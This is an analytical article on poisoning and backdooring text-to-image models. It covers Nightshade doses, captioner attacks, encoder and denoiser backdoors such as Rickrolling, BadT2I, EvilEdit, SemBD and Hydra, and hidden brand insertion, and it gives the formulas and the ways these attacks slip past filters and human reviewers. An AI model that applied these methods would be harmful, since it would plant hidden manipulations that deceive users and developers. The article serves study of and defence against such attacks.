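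About 100 such pictures were enough to attack each of four models successfully. One was the model trained on a million pairs. The other three, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), were finished models that the researchers updated with 100,000 new pairs. With 50 poisoned pictures, the attack already succeeded 70–80% of the time. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

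The poisoning also affected concepts that the attacker had not targeted. With 100 poisoned pictures in SDXL's training data, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the poisoned concept and 76% on its closest neighbours, such as "puppy" for "dog". The rate was 22% for concepts further away in the text encoder's output and 5% for most others, which is within the error rate of a clean model. With 300 poisoned pictures, the 22% rose to 55%. Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, even when the prompt didn't mention fantasy.

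Attacking 250 concepts at once damaged the model's pictures in general, raising FID from 15.0 to 39.6. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the attacks used 25,000 poisoned pictures in total, 100 per concept, alongside 100,000 clean ones.

The spread to related prompts helps artists, because a company can't avoid the damage by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in prompts. Someone planting hidden content wants to limit the spread, since each additional prompt that gives odd results is another chance for users to notice. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) reports this problem in models poisoned to return unsafe images for harmless prompts. The poisoning also affected other prompts, which made the attack less stealthy, and the paper identifies similarity between concepts as an important cause.

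A standard quality test, which averages over prompts on many subjects, can still miss this spread. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) imitated Nightshade with 100 mislabelled pet pictures and measured how much the text encoder's output changed for each prompt. The output changed most for prompts about dogs, the poisoned concept, less for prompts about cats, and least for unrelated prompts.

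### How many pictures an attacker needs

If n is the number of poisoned pictures, N the size of the dataset and f the share of captions that mention the concept, then

dose per dataset = n / N

dose per concept = n / (f · N)

If an attacker adds 100 pictures to LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million, the dose for the whole dataset is about 0.00002%. The word "alien" appears in 0.0087% of the captions, or about 52,200 pictures, so the same 100 pictures give a dose of 0.19% for that concept, roughly 11,500 times as high.

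Shan and colleagues also found that the required dose grows in proportion to the clean data. On average, an attack succeeded when the poisoned pictures amounted to 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept, including those with neighbouring words. Applying this to three words from their frequency table gives the following estimates:

| Word | Pictures with the word in LAION-Aesthetic | 100 poisoned pictures as a share of these | Pictures expected in an update of 100,000 | Poisoned pictures needed under the 2% rule |
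|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 1,320,000 | 0.008% | 220 | about 203,000 |
| dragon | 294,000 | 0.03% | 49 | about 12,500 |
| alien | 52,200 | 0.19% | 9 | about 1,400 |

The well-known figure of 100 pictures therefore applies to a modest update or a small training run. In an update with the same mix of words, 100 poisoned pictures would outnumber clean pictures of aliens eleven to one. To poison a model during its original training on 600 million pairs, an attacker would need over a thousand pictures for "alien" and about 200,000 for "night". These estimates are uncertain because the researchers measured the 2% rule on the model trained on a million pairs, and I am not aware of a test at full scale.

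An advertiser would want to poison common words like "coffee", which are likely to be among the harder ones to poison. But an advertiser might be satisfied if a logo appeared on one cup in ten, whereas Nightshade replaces the whole concept. The Nightshade experiments did not measure how many poisoned images this smaller change would require.

Spending the $60 estimated by Carlini and colleagues wouldn't necessarily produce a successful attack either. It would buy about 40,000 pictures but leave their captions unchanged, and at the frequency above only three or four of those captions would mention aliens. An attacker would have to choose domains by the captions of their pictures, and would probably pay more per picture.

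### Whether filtering and curation prevent poisoning

A common objection is that large developers filter their data, write new captions and can license pictures instead of copying them from the web. The evidence supports this objection for the attacks of 2023, but less strongly for newer ones.

In the original tests, the filter that compared pictures with captions found only 47% of Nightshade's pictures and again wrongly flagged 10% of the clean data. Removing the flagged pictures lowered the attack success rate by less than four percentage points. Two years later, in *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. Because anyone can download Nightshade, they could make their own examples and use them to train a network to reconstruct the hidden change, which they could then subtract from the picture. *Interpreting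 Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the success to the regular structure of these changes, which sets them apart from the natural variation in a photograph.

This is bad news for artists. Filtering out Nightshade pictures would at least respect their wishes, but developers who clean the pictures can train on them. Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025) reports that Nightshade and its sister program Glaze have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that users of such tools still risk having their work used without consent.

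General-purpose tools may soon make specialised cleaning unnecessary. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) removed hidden changes made by six protection schemes by giving ordinary image-editing models instructions such as "Denoise the image". They did not test Nightshade, so the result is only indirect evidence against it. Cleaning hundreds of millions of pictures this way would also require a lot of computation.

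Writing new captions for training images stops simple mislabelling. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) examined 13 image models and found that since DALL-E 3, every developer that disclosed its captioning method had used a vision-language model, which describes pictures in words. If an attacker labels a picture of a cat as a dog, this model replaces the false label with a correct caption.

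But attackers can target the captioner itself. Wu and colleagues, from the same Chicago group as Nightshade's makers, altered pictures too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the captioner describe something else, such as a cat instead of a statue. This worked on 71–93% of the pictures, depending on the dataset and captioner. The researchers then fine-tuned three image models on 12,500 pairs, including 125 successfully miscaptioned pictures for each of 25 concepts. The models drew something other than the requested concept 94–99% of the time, compared with about 9% for a clean model. The rate was highest for FLUX, whose denoiser is a transformer, so the attack is not limited to older designs. In one of the models, just 25 pictures per concept raised the rate above 60%. With 125 pictures per concept, each concept's poison made up 1% of the training set, but all 25 together made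 up a quarter of it, far more than an outsider could expect to place in a commercial dataset.

An attacker who buys expired domains can change the images hosted there, but not the captions in the published list. If the developer replaces those captions with automatic ones, the attacker can influence them too, through the images. *Shadowcast* poisoned vision-language models, which can write such captions, with as few as 50 samples, for example to make them describe junk food as healthy.

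Defences against miscaptioning have drawbacks. Simple changes to the pictures disrupted most attacks until Wu and colleagues adapted the attacks. A stronger cleaning method worked better but led to poorer captions. The attack also succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioners from Google and Microsoft whose parameters the researchers could not see. This does not show that it would work on the captioners either company uses to prepare its own training data.

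Training only on licensed pictures would keep out images planted by strangers on the web, though the developer would still have to trust the supplier. A small company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand pictures from the web has more reason to worry about poisoning than a large developer, because it has fewer clean examples to dilute the poison and probably fewer people to check the data.

Most of these defences check for captions that don't match the image or for hidden changes to the pixels. A genuine photograph of a branded coffee cup with the caption "a cup of coffee on a desk" has neither. A detailed automatic caption might name the brand, which would weaken the link between the logo and the word "coffee", but the filters would still find nothing to reject. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) showed that poisoned data can make a model add logos to its images without a trigger. Attackers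 can use related methods to make models produce socially biased images or copies of protected works.

A developer could instead watch for a sudden increase in pictures of one concept. Shan and colleagues tested this by drawing pairs of random 500,000-item samples from the same dataset. For more than 19% of concepts, the number of pictures differed by over 30% between the two samples, although neither was poisoned. Adding 300 poisoned pictures to a million-pair training set changed the frequency of most targeted concepts by less than 30%.

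## Manipulation of the model's own components

An attacker who poisons training data depends on a developer collecting it, but someone who controls the model file or the service around it can change a component directly. They can alter the prompt before the model receives it, or modify the text encoder or the denoiser.

### Hidden prompt rewriting

The provider of a hosted model can add a brand name to prompts, so that "a cup of coffee on a desk" reaches the model as "a cup of Brand X coffee on a desk". Inspecting the model file would not reveal the added words, and the provider can remove them at any time.

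Providers have rewritten prompts for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to advertising. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would generate a more varied set of people when a prompt, such as a request for a firefighter, specified no race or gender. The announcement didn't explain how. Some users then asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its text. Words such as "black" and "female" appeared on the signs, which suggested that the software was adding them to the prompts. OpenAI was more open about DALL-E 3, in which a language model expanded each request into a longer description and the programming interface returned the rewritten prompt with the picture.

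A short prompt leaves most of the picture undecided, so the system has to fill in the rest. Rewriting the prompt to do this is ordinary product design as long as it helps users get what they asked for and the provider tells them about it. DALL-E 3 meets both conditions fairly easily. DALL-E 2 is less clear, because OpenAI disclosed the purpose but not the added words. Adding a brand name that a sponsor pays for and the user never sees would be hidden manipulation.

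A provider that rewrites prompts doesn't need a backdoor, because it can add the brand to the prompt. Backdoors are more useful to someone who controls the model file but not the service. If the trigger is an unusual character, that person also needs a way to get it into other people's prompts. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) suggests that an attacker could publish a prompt-improvement tool that secretly inserts the trigger.

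### Changing the text encoder

The attack is named after rickrolling, an internet joke in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In the example behind the name, a user asks for boats on a lake, but one "o" in the prompt is the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, and this causes the altered model to draw Rick Astley.

Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. They started with two identical copies, kept one as a reference and trained the other to make this sum as small as possible:

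L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

L_utility = average of d(E(w), E′(w)) over ordinary prompts w

L_backdoor = average of d(E(y), E′(v*)) over prompts v* that contain the trigger

- E is the clean encoder and E′ the altered one.
- y is the prompt whose picture the attacker wants.
- d measures how far apart two encoder outputs are. The researchers used the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when the outputs point in the same direction.
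- β sets the weight of the backdoor relative to normal behaviour.

The first term keeps the altered encoder's output for "boats on a lake" close to the clean encoder's. When the same prompt contains the Cyrillic letter, the second term pushes the output toward the clean encoder's output for a prompt about Rick Astley. The denoiser then works normally but receives the wrong text encoding.

In this version, y is the same for every prompt, so the user's words no longer matter. In a second version, which is closer to product placement, y is the user's prompt with an extra attribute, such as a style or an object, and the rest of the scene remains.

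The attack requires only a collection of English text, with no pictures and none of the encoder's original training data. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes. The researchers also pointed out that the same procedure can be used benignly, to erase what an encoder has learned about phrases connected with nudity or violence.

Struppek and colleagues thought a simple success rate described image generation poorly, so they first measured how similar the encoder's outputs for different triggered prompts had become. Later studies do report success rates. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and succeeded in 98% of cases when replacing the whole scene, 99% when replacing an object and 98% when imposing a style. FID on ordinary prompts rose very little, from 19.7 to at most 20.1.

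An altered encoder can only trigger images that the denoiser can already generate. It could make the model produce a famous logo, but not the logo of a company founded last month.

### Changing the denoiser

An attacker who wants to add something new has to change the denoiser. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) did this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. They considered two kinds of attacker, a company that trains a model for a customer and a publisher who releases an altered model as a clean one.

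Their method, BadT2I, also combines two goals:

L = λ · L_backdoor + (1 − λ) · L_regular

L_regular = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

The symbols are those of the ordinary training objective, except that c is short for the text encoder's output and ε̂ stands for a frozen copy of the clean denoiser. L_regular therefore keeps the two denoisers' predictions close together on prompts without the trigger. L_backdoor takes one of three forms:

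- The pixel variant puts a fixed patch in the upper left corner of the picture. The attacker pastes the patch into training pictures, adds the trigger to their captions and trains as usual: L_backdoor = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t^patch, t, c_trigger) − ε‖² ].
- The object variant turns one thing into another, for example a dog into a cat. The altered denoiser receives a noisy cat picture with the word "dog" and the trigger in its caption, and learns to predict what the clean denoiser predicts for the same picture with the correct caption: L_backdoor = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t^cat, t, c_dog+trigger) − ε̂(z_t^cat, t, c_cat)‖² ].
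- The style variant does the same with a style. The altered denoiser learns to treat the trigger as if the user had added "black and white photo" to the prompt: L_backdoor = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_trigger) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_style)‖² ].

The pixel variant succeeded most often, with rates between 88.5% and 98.8% for three patches. The object variant succeeded 65.8% of the time when changing dogs into cats and 73.0% when changing motorbikes into bicycles. The style variant's success rates were between 60.1% and 75.7%. FID on ordinary prompts was 12.97 for the clean model and between 12.75 and 13.44 for the altered ones.

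The object variant generalized to a word that had not occurred in the backdoor training. When the prompt mentioned a puppy, the model drew a kitten. Zhai and colleagues also used cross-attention to map which parts of the picture responded to the trigger. For the pixel variant, it was the corner with the patch; for the style variant, the whole picture; and for the object variant, the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears.

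The patch remained almost unchanged after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning on clean pictures with the trigger in its original position in the captions removed the patch quickly, but a user would first have to find out what the trigger was.

### Editing weights directly

BadT2I still needs images and several hours of training. *EvilEdit: Backdooring text-to-image diffusion models in one second* (Hao Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs neither. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Awakening the Hydra*, EvilEdit creates a backdoor through a calculation on the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the image.

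Each of these layers contains two matrices that turn the text encoder's output c into the keys and values of the attention formula: K = W_k c and V = W_v c. If an attacker changes such a matrix W so that it gives the trigger the result that belongs to the target, the rest of the denoiser responds as if the user had typed the target. The simplest version of this problem, with one trigger token, is to find a new matrix W′ that minimises

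‖W′c_trigger − W c_target‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first part plants the backdoor and the second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. No training is necessary, because ordinary least-squares algebra gives the exact answer:

W′ = W + W(c_target − c_trigger) c_triggerᵀ / (λ + ‖c_trigger‖²)

The edit also shifts the result for any other token in proportion to c_triggerᵀc, the overlap between the trigger and that token's encoder output c. The result for a similar token moves part of the way towards the target, while the result for a token with no overlap is unchanged. This kind of edit therefore can't be confined entirely to its trigger unless the trigger has no overlap with anything else users type.

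When Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it replaced the object in 100% of cases, and FID was slightly better than for the clean model. On Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor with two text encoders, the success rate was 46%. Another older method, which plants the backdoor by personalising the model with a few pictures, fell from 92% to 6%, while Rickrolling dropped only slightly, to 98%. These tests used one target for each type of attack, and the researchers, who were proposing their own method, may have adapted competing methods to the new model less carefully. Still, an attack's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a poor guide to how well it would work on other models.

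### Models with several text encoders

Many recent open-weight models combine several text encoders. FLUX has two, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four. This might make encoder attacks harder, since the clean encoders still pass on what the user wrote.

Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which also uses a transformer as its denoiser. Two of its three encoders, CLIP-L and CLIP-G, are CLIP models, and the third, T5-XXL, is a much larger language model. They applied the Rickrolling method to each encoder separately, then tried all seven combinations to find the smallest one that worked as well as altering all three. They then repeated the attack on that combination with adapters instead of full retraining.

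| What the attacker changes | Encoders needed | Success with full retraining | Success with adapters | FID with adapters (clean model: 24.46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scene | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 25.01 |
| One object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 24.78 |
| The style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 24.29 |
| An action, such as pointing | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 24.54 |

The extra encoders therefore offered some protection against the crudest attack, which replaces the whole scene, but little against subtler ones. Altering only the two CLIP encoders replaced the whole scene in 70% of cases, and altering a single encoder was enough to turn a dog into a cat or a cup. An attacker could leave T5-XXL, which contains about 85% of all the encoder parameters, unaltered for everything except replacing the whole scene. Actions were harder to change even with all three encoders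 altered, perhaps because the denoiser has more influence on how two figures relate to each other.

The adapters contained 6 to 11 million values, compared with 5.6 billion in the three encoders together. An attacker therefore needs much less computing power than the size of a modern encoder suggests.

The tests were fairly easy. For objects and actions, the researchers used short prompts written by ChatGPT, such as "a dog on the sofa", and for scenes and styles they used 50 captions. Other models judged whether each attack succeeded. The trigger was again a Cyrillic "o", which an ordinary user would hardly ever type. The results show that using several encoders doesn't prevent a backdoor, but they are weaker evidence of how well one would work with long prompts from a design studio.

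### Triggers defined by meaning

An attacker who uses an everyday trigger word, such as "burger" in BAGM, does not need to insert it into prompts because users type it themselves, but an investigator can search for it. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a situation instead of a word, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" activates the backdoor, as do many other sentences with the same meaning.

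Their method, SemBD, changes the same cross-attention matrices as EvilEdit but finds the new values by training:

L = L_backdoor + λ · L_reg

L_backdoor = Σ ( α_k‖W′_k c_i − W_k c_target‖² + α_v‖W′_v c_i − W_v c_target‖² )

Each c_i is the text encoder's output for one paraphrase of the trigger, and α_k and α_v weight the two matrices. L_reg has the same form, but it compares the altered model's result for each fragment of the trigger sentence with the clean model's result for that fragment. A prompt that mentions only a cat, or a cat in a garden, should therefore still produce an ordinary picture.

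The attack works on sentences it was not trained on because the encoder gives similar outputs to sentences with similar meanings. If the outputs for two prompts y and y′ differ by at most ε, their keys can't differ by much either:

‖K(y) − K(y′)‖ ≤ ε‖W_k‖

The same holds for the values. All the prompts close enough to the trigger's meaning therefore end up near the target together.

The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 new paraphrases for the test. The average success rate over five pairs of trigger and target was 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL. The attack worked on both models, whereas EvilEdit largely depended on the older one, although neither model is a recent design.

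The boundary of the trigger was less sharp. Without L_reg, 78% of incomplete triggers activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on XL. With it, the overall rates fell to 3% and 6%. But a closer breakdown by missing element gave higher figures for some prompts:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
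| Object missing | 3.0% | 0% |
| Scene missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Similar situation | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0% | 0% |

A user of the altered XL model who describes a cat chasing a butterfly without mentioning a garden would thus get the attacker's picture about three times in ten. An attacker who wants secrecy would see this as a defect. An advertiser whose brand appears in nearly all scenes of friends drinking coffee outdoors might not mind if it also appeared in some indoor ones. The experiments did not test brands, though, and users would describe such a specific situation far less often than they would use the word "coffee".

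### Whether the rest of the model stays normal

Most of these studies describe the altered model as normal apart from the backdoor, citing FID and CLIP scores averaged over thousands of varied prompts. Such averages can hide quite large changes. SemBD's FID on ordinary prompts was 23.83, better than the clean model's 24.49, yet its pictures differed from the clean model's. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured the difference with LPIPS, which compares two pictures through the features of a neural network and gives zero if they are identical. SemBD scored 0.33, compared with 0.18 for Rickrolling, 0.19 for EvilEdit and 0.23 for BadT2I.

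Triggers made of ordinary words can cause more visible problems. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion", the patch also appeared on prompts that contained only some of these words. They could prevent this by including partial phrases in the training as examples of normal behaviour, but an attacker would have to anticipate the problem to do so.

As in their Nightshade test, Chen and Zhu looked for damage among ordinary prompts that resemble the attacker's target. They used the Rickrolling attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to plant a backdoor that makes pictures black and white when the trigger is present. When they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the altered model drew the cat in colour. The backdoor had damaged the model's ability to follow an ordinary request for a black and white picture.

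They call this semantic drift and measure it as

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_altered(x))

where f_clean(x) and f_altered(x) are the two encoders' outputs for the same prompt x. If an encoder attack affected only triggered prompts, the drift would be close to zero everywhere else. For the black-and-white backdoor, the researchers compared 120 prompts that asked for this style in various words with 120 matching prompts that asked for a plain photo or image. The average drift was 9.43 times as high in the first group. For a backdoor that makes pictures blurry the ratio was 3.17, and for one that inserts a dog it was 1.50.

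The pictures confirmed part of this. With the black-and-white backdoor, the match between prompt and picture became significantly worse for prompts about that style than for others (p < 0.001). CLIP scores fell by about a third for some prompts, whereas the original Rickrolling study found an average decline of only about 0.02, from 0.30 to 0.28.

There was no significant difference with the dog backdoor (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that results for some dog prompts were still much worse, but their figures only weakly support this. Among the worst 5% of prompts, the loss was slightly larger for dog prompts than for unrelated ones (0.026 against 0.023), and among the worst 1% it was slightly smaller. Objects seem much easier than styles to plant without side effects, so a planted product would probably be harder to notice than a planted style.

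Their explanation is that training pushes all triggered prompts towards one point in the encoder's output while trying to hold ordinary prompts in place. The target itself hardly moves, but its surroundings become distorted. If x₀ is the target and δ a small change in meaning, the drift vector Δf, which is the altered encoder's output minus the clean one's, is approximately

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J·δ

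The matrix J describes how quickly the drift changes as the meaning moves away from the target. Chen and Zhu found that the drift changed faster around the black-and-white target than around unrelated prompts, mostly along a few directions. An attack that adjusted only the encoder's entry for a single placeholder word caused almost no such damage. The study did not cover attacks on the denoiser, but its results suggest that investigators can learn more about an altered encoder by testing prompts close to a suspected target than by running a general quality test.

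Planting many backdoors in one model causes further damage. Backdoors could accumulate on Civitai or Hugging Face if one user after another altered the same model. Wang and colleagues simulated eight attackers who modified the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn, planting between 50 and 500 concepts in total. Each concept linked a trigger and an ordinary object to a different object, for example a trigger and sunglasses to a sandwich. An attack succeeded if triggered prompts produced the attacker's object, and clean accuracy was the share of pictures from untriggered prompts that matched the prompt. People judged a sample of 100 pictures per model.

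| Concepts planted | EvilEdit: success / clean accuracy | Rickrolling: success / clean accuracy | Hydra: success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.3% / 60.1% | 74.2% / 91.3% | 98.8% / 98.3% |
| 150 | 56.3% / 40.8% | 60.3% / 90.7% | 97.6% / 98.6% |
| 250 | 38.6% / 45.3% | 66.3% / 91.3% | 98.5% / 97.9% |
| 500 | 25.8% / 22.4% | 62.7% / 80.8% | 97.5% / 96.6% |

With 500 concepts, EvilEdit practically ruined the model. Its FID was 80.9, compared with 18.7 for the clean model, and users would have noticed the difference. The least-squares formula may explain this, since each edit adds a correction to the same matrices and every correction also shifts the words that overlap with its trigger. Wang and colleagues report identical EvilEdit figures, down to the last decimal, for three different test datasets, so these should probably count as one result.

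Rickrolling did better, with an FID of 22.5 at 500 concepts, but roughly one in five pictures generated without a trigger no longer matched its prompt. Hydra, the researchers' own method, is designed to avoid such conflicts by searching for triggers that disturb other concepts as little as possible and training the text encoder and the denoiser together on triggered and ordinary prompts. It also worked on Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, where 96.6% and 94.7% of attacks succeeded. The interference seen with older methods therefore does not set a general limit on how many associations an attacker can plant.

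Attacks that use different methods also interfere with each other, but not enough to make them ineffective. When Wang and colleagues planted Hydra's backdoors first and then applied five other attacks to the same model, Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 91.3%.

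## Hidden brand placement in advertising images

Most of the experiments above planted cats, dogs or visual styles. Two studies planted brands and imagined an advertiser as the attacker. In BAGM, by Vice and colleagues, a user types an everyday word such as "burger" and gets a particular chain's burger. In *Silent Branding Attack*, the user can type anything and sometimes gets a company's logo. Both are laboratory demonstrations on models the researchers ran themselves.

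### How often clean models draw brands

Image models that have not been tampered with also draw logos. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine image models for 30 everyday objects without naming a brand and counted the clear logos by hand. For cola, they found a logo in 9% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0% from version 2.1, 41% from XL and 74% from the newest version tested. Midjourney put a logo on 17 of 20 laptops, and DALL-E 3 put a logo on none. None of the open-weight models put a clear logo on wallets or fries.

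Asking for no brand didn't reliably keep logos out of the images. Adding "without brand" to the prompt raised the share of laptops generated by FLUX that had a logo from 24% to 59%.

*CIDER* (2025) calls this tendency brand bias, and it seems to grow as models improve. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) scored the presence of brand elements at 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.75 for version 3.5, but it used prompts chosen to elicit brands.

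None of this suggests that anyone paid for the logos. Famous brands appear in many photographs, which is enough to explain the logos. One of the nine models, TongYiWangXiang, belongs to an early investor in the carmaker Xpeng, yet according to Chang and colleagues it favoured Tesla. The evidence for this is thin, since only two of its 20 electric cars had a clear logo.

A market leader therefore has less to gain from an attack than a newcomer. If a model already puts a famous logo on three out of four colas, an attack can add that logo only to the remaining quarter, whereas a new drink's logo could be added to all of them.

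### BAGM: a brand behind an everyday word

Vice and colleagues tested three ways for the provider in the burger story to insert the paying company's brand.

The surface attack changes the list of numbers that the tokenizer produces. A few lines of code search the list for the number that stands for "burger" and, if they find it, insert the brand's numbers before or after it, or replace it with them. This resembles hidden prompt rewriting, but it happens after the text has become numbers, so a log of the users' prompts would look normal. Vice and colleagues think that an expert could find the code fairly easily, but that most people would miss it inside an app or a software kit.

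The shallow attack fine-tunes the text encoder on pictures of branded products with ordinary captions, without changing the tokenizer. The encoder then represents "coffee" much as it would "Starbucks coffee". The deep attack trains the denoiser on the same kind of pairs, so the denoiser draws the brand even though the encoder represents "coffee" accurately.

For this training, the researchers built a dataset called Marketable Foods. They collected about 3,000 stock pictures from the web and removed those that showed a competing brand, no logo, or the wrong subject, such as a building with a small sign. This left 1,376 pictures: 257 of McDonald's burgers, 618 of Coca-Cola drinks and 501 of Starbucks coffees. Each attack used only 250 pictures per brand, and any large food company has more product photographs than that.

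For the test, the researchers took prompts from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, and used those that mentioned a burger, a drink or coffee. They generated about 21,000 pictures and measured the brand's presence in two ways. A CLIP classifier labelled each picture as the ordinary product, the branded product or something else. A captioning model also described each picture, and the researchers checked whether the description named the brand. The table gives the classifier's figure first and the captioner's second.

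| Model | Clean model, classifier only | Surface attack | Shallow attack | Deep attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | about 14% | 47.2% / 11.8% | 87.9% / 39.4% | 75.7% / 25.0% |
| Kandinsky | about 17% | 69.8% / 20.5% | 68.7% / 25.1% | 59.8% / 29.0% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | about 22% | 87.5% / 34.3% | 71.4% / 17.1% | 66.8% / 7.8% |

Dividing each result by the increase that Vice and colleagues report for it gives the clean rate. This rate is the same for all attacks on a given model, except the surface attack on Stable Diffusion. Vice and colleagues report a 2.30-fold increase for that attack, but its result, 47.2%, is about 3.3 times the clean rate implied by the other two attacks on the model.

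The well-known claim that BAGM increases branded output more than fivefold is true for two of the nine combinations of attack and model. The shallow and deep attacks on Stable Diffusion increased it by factors of 6.15 and 5.30, and the other factors are between about three and four. The factor is a poor measure of success because it depends heavily on how often the model produced branded pictures before the attack. For DeepFloyd-IF that rate was 22%, so even a brand in every picture would be only a 4.5-fold increase. Despite its smaller factor, the surface attack on DeepFloyd-IF produced branded pictures about as often as the best attack on Stable Diffusion.

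After the deep attack on DeepFloyd-IF, the classifier counted 67% of the pictures as branded, while the captioner named the brand in 8%. The classifier probably counts too many, because it has to choose between three groups and may label a plain red can as Coca-Cola. The captioner certainly misses some, since it can accurately describe a Starbucks cup as "a cup of coffee". The share of pictures in which a person would recognise the brand is somewhere between the two figures, and could be far below 67%.

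Vice and colleagues also measured robustness, the share of pictures that the classifier identified as showing the product, branded or not. For Stable Diffusion, this share rose from about 75% with the original model to between 87% and 95% with the altered ones. The product seems to take up more of the picture in the altered models' output, which would suit an advertiser but might alert an attentive user. On prompts without a trigger, the match between picture and prompt changed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

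The surface attack works only with brands that the model can already depict. Its success on DeepFloyd-IF led the researchers to conclude that pictures of the three brands were in that model's original training data. A company with a new logo would have to use a different method.

### Silent Branding: a logo without a trigger

*Silent Branding Attack* solves this problem with poisoned data. It starts from a small experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that described everything except the toy. They then asked the model for images such as a cosy campfire scene, and the toy appeared in every one.

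The training objective explains why. The model can link an object to a word when captions mention the object, but if no caption does, the text doesn't distinguish the pictures that contain it from those that don't. If the object is in a share q of the training pictures, a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would put it in the same share of its own pictures, whatever the prompt.

To turn the toy into a logo, the researchers wrote a program that hides the logo in existing pictures:

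1. It fine-tunes a copy of Stable Diffusion XL on a few images of the logo, so that this copy can draw it.
2. It adds a little noise to a picture, has the copy redraw it with the instruction that a logo is pasted on it, and repeats this until the logo emerges somewhere. A backpack or a mug tends to be a natural place.
3. It marks that spot and redraws only the spot, in the style of the original picture, until a detection program recognises the logo.
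4. It enlarges the spot and sharpens the details, because a blurred logo would teach the model a blurred logo.

The captions stay the same. The imagined attacker, the owner of a company called Avengers, uploads the finished dataset to a site for sharing training data, where users download it to get a better image model.

The researchers tested two datasets, one of high-quality pictures made with Midjourney and one of tarot cards for teaching a model the tarot style. They generated 100 pictures with varied prompts for each of eight invented logos and averaged the results.

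| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney set: generated pictures with the logo | Tarot set: generated pictures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

All these rates are well below q because the model learns the pattern imperfectly and the detector misses logos drawn in a very different style. Logos also take time to appear, so a user who stops training early might never see one. When a quarter of the pictures were poisoned, the first logo appeared after an average of 28 passes through the data for the Midjourney pictures and 82 for the tarot cards. The researchers looked at only four pictures after each pass, so occasional logos may have appeared earlier.

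When every training picture was poisoned, the attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (27.6% for the Midjourney set and 44.9% for the tarot cards) and on FLUX (23.9% and 33.9%). The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the models, which differ in resolution as well as design. The program doesn't optimise the pictures for any particular model, so an attacker would not need to know which one the user will train.

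Quality checks would not have caught the change, because the CLIP score was nearly the same after training on the clean Midjourney pictures (0.314) as after training on the poisoned ones (0.313).

The human review is perhaps the most worrying result. Participants looked at 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, and 25 originals, and decided whether each was fit for training. They easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted in at random, but rejected only around 1% of the pictures with blended logos, about the same share as for the originals. GPT-4o rejected slightly more of the blended pictures, but not many more than it did of the originals. People who were shown the logo first could find it in the altered model's output when asked to look for it.

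### What this would mean for a campaign

Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on the dataset with a quarter of its pictures poisoned, then generates 10,000 pictures for a client. About 1,050 of them (10.5%) would contain the logo. If each of those reaches 1,000 people, the hidden brand's owner gets roughly a million views without paying for advertising space.

The 10.5% rate comes from 800 pictures, so sampling error alone could put the number with the logo between about 840 and 1,260. Differences in logos, prompts and training settings could easily move it further. The agency would also discard most of its pictures, and the logo's survival depends on whether the art director notices it. At 10.5%, Unilever's average of 400 assets per product would include 42 with the logo, so someone could see the same odd symbol twice.

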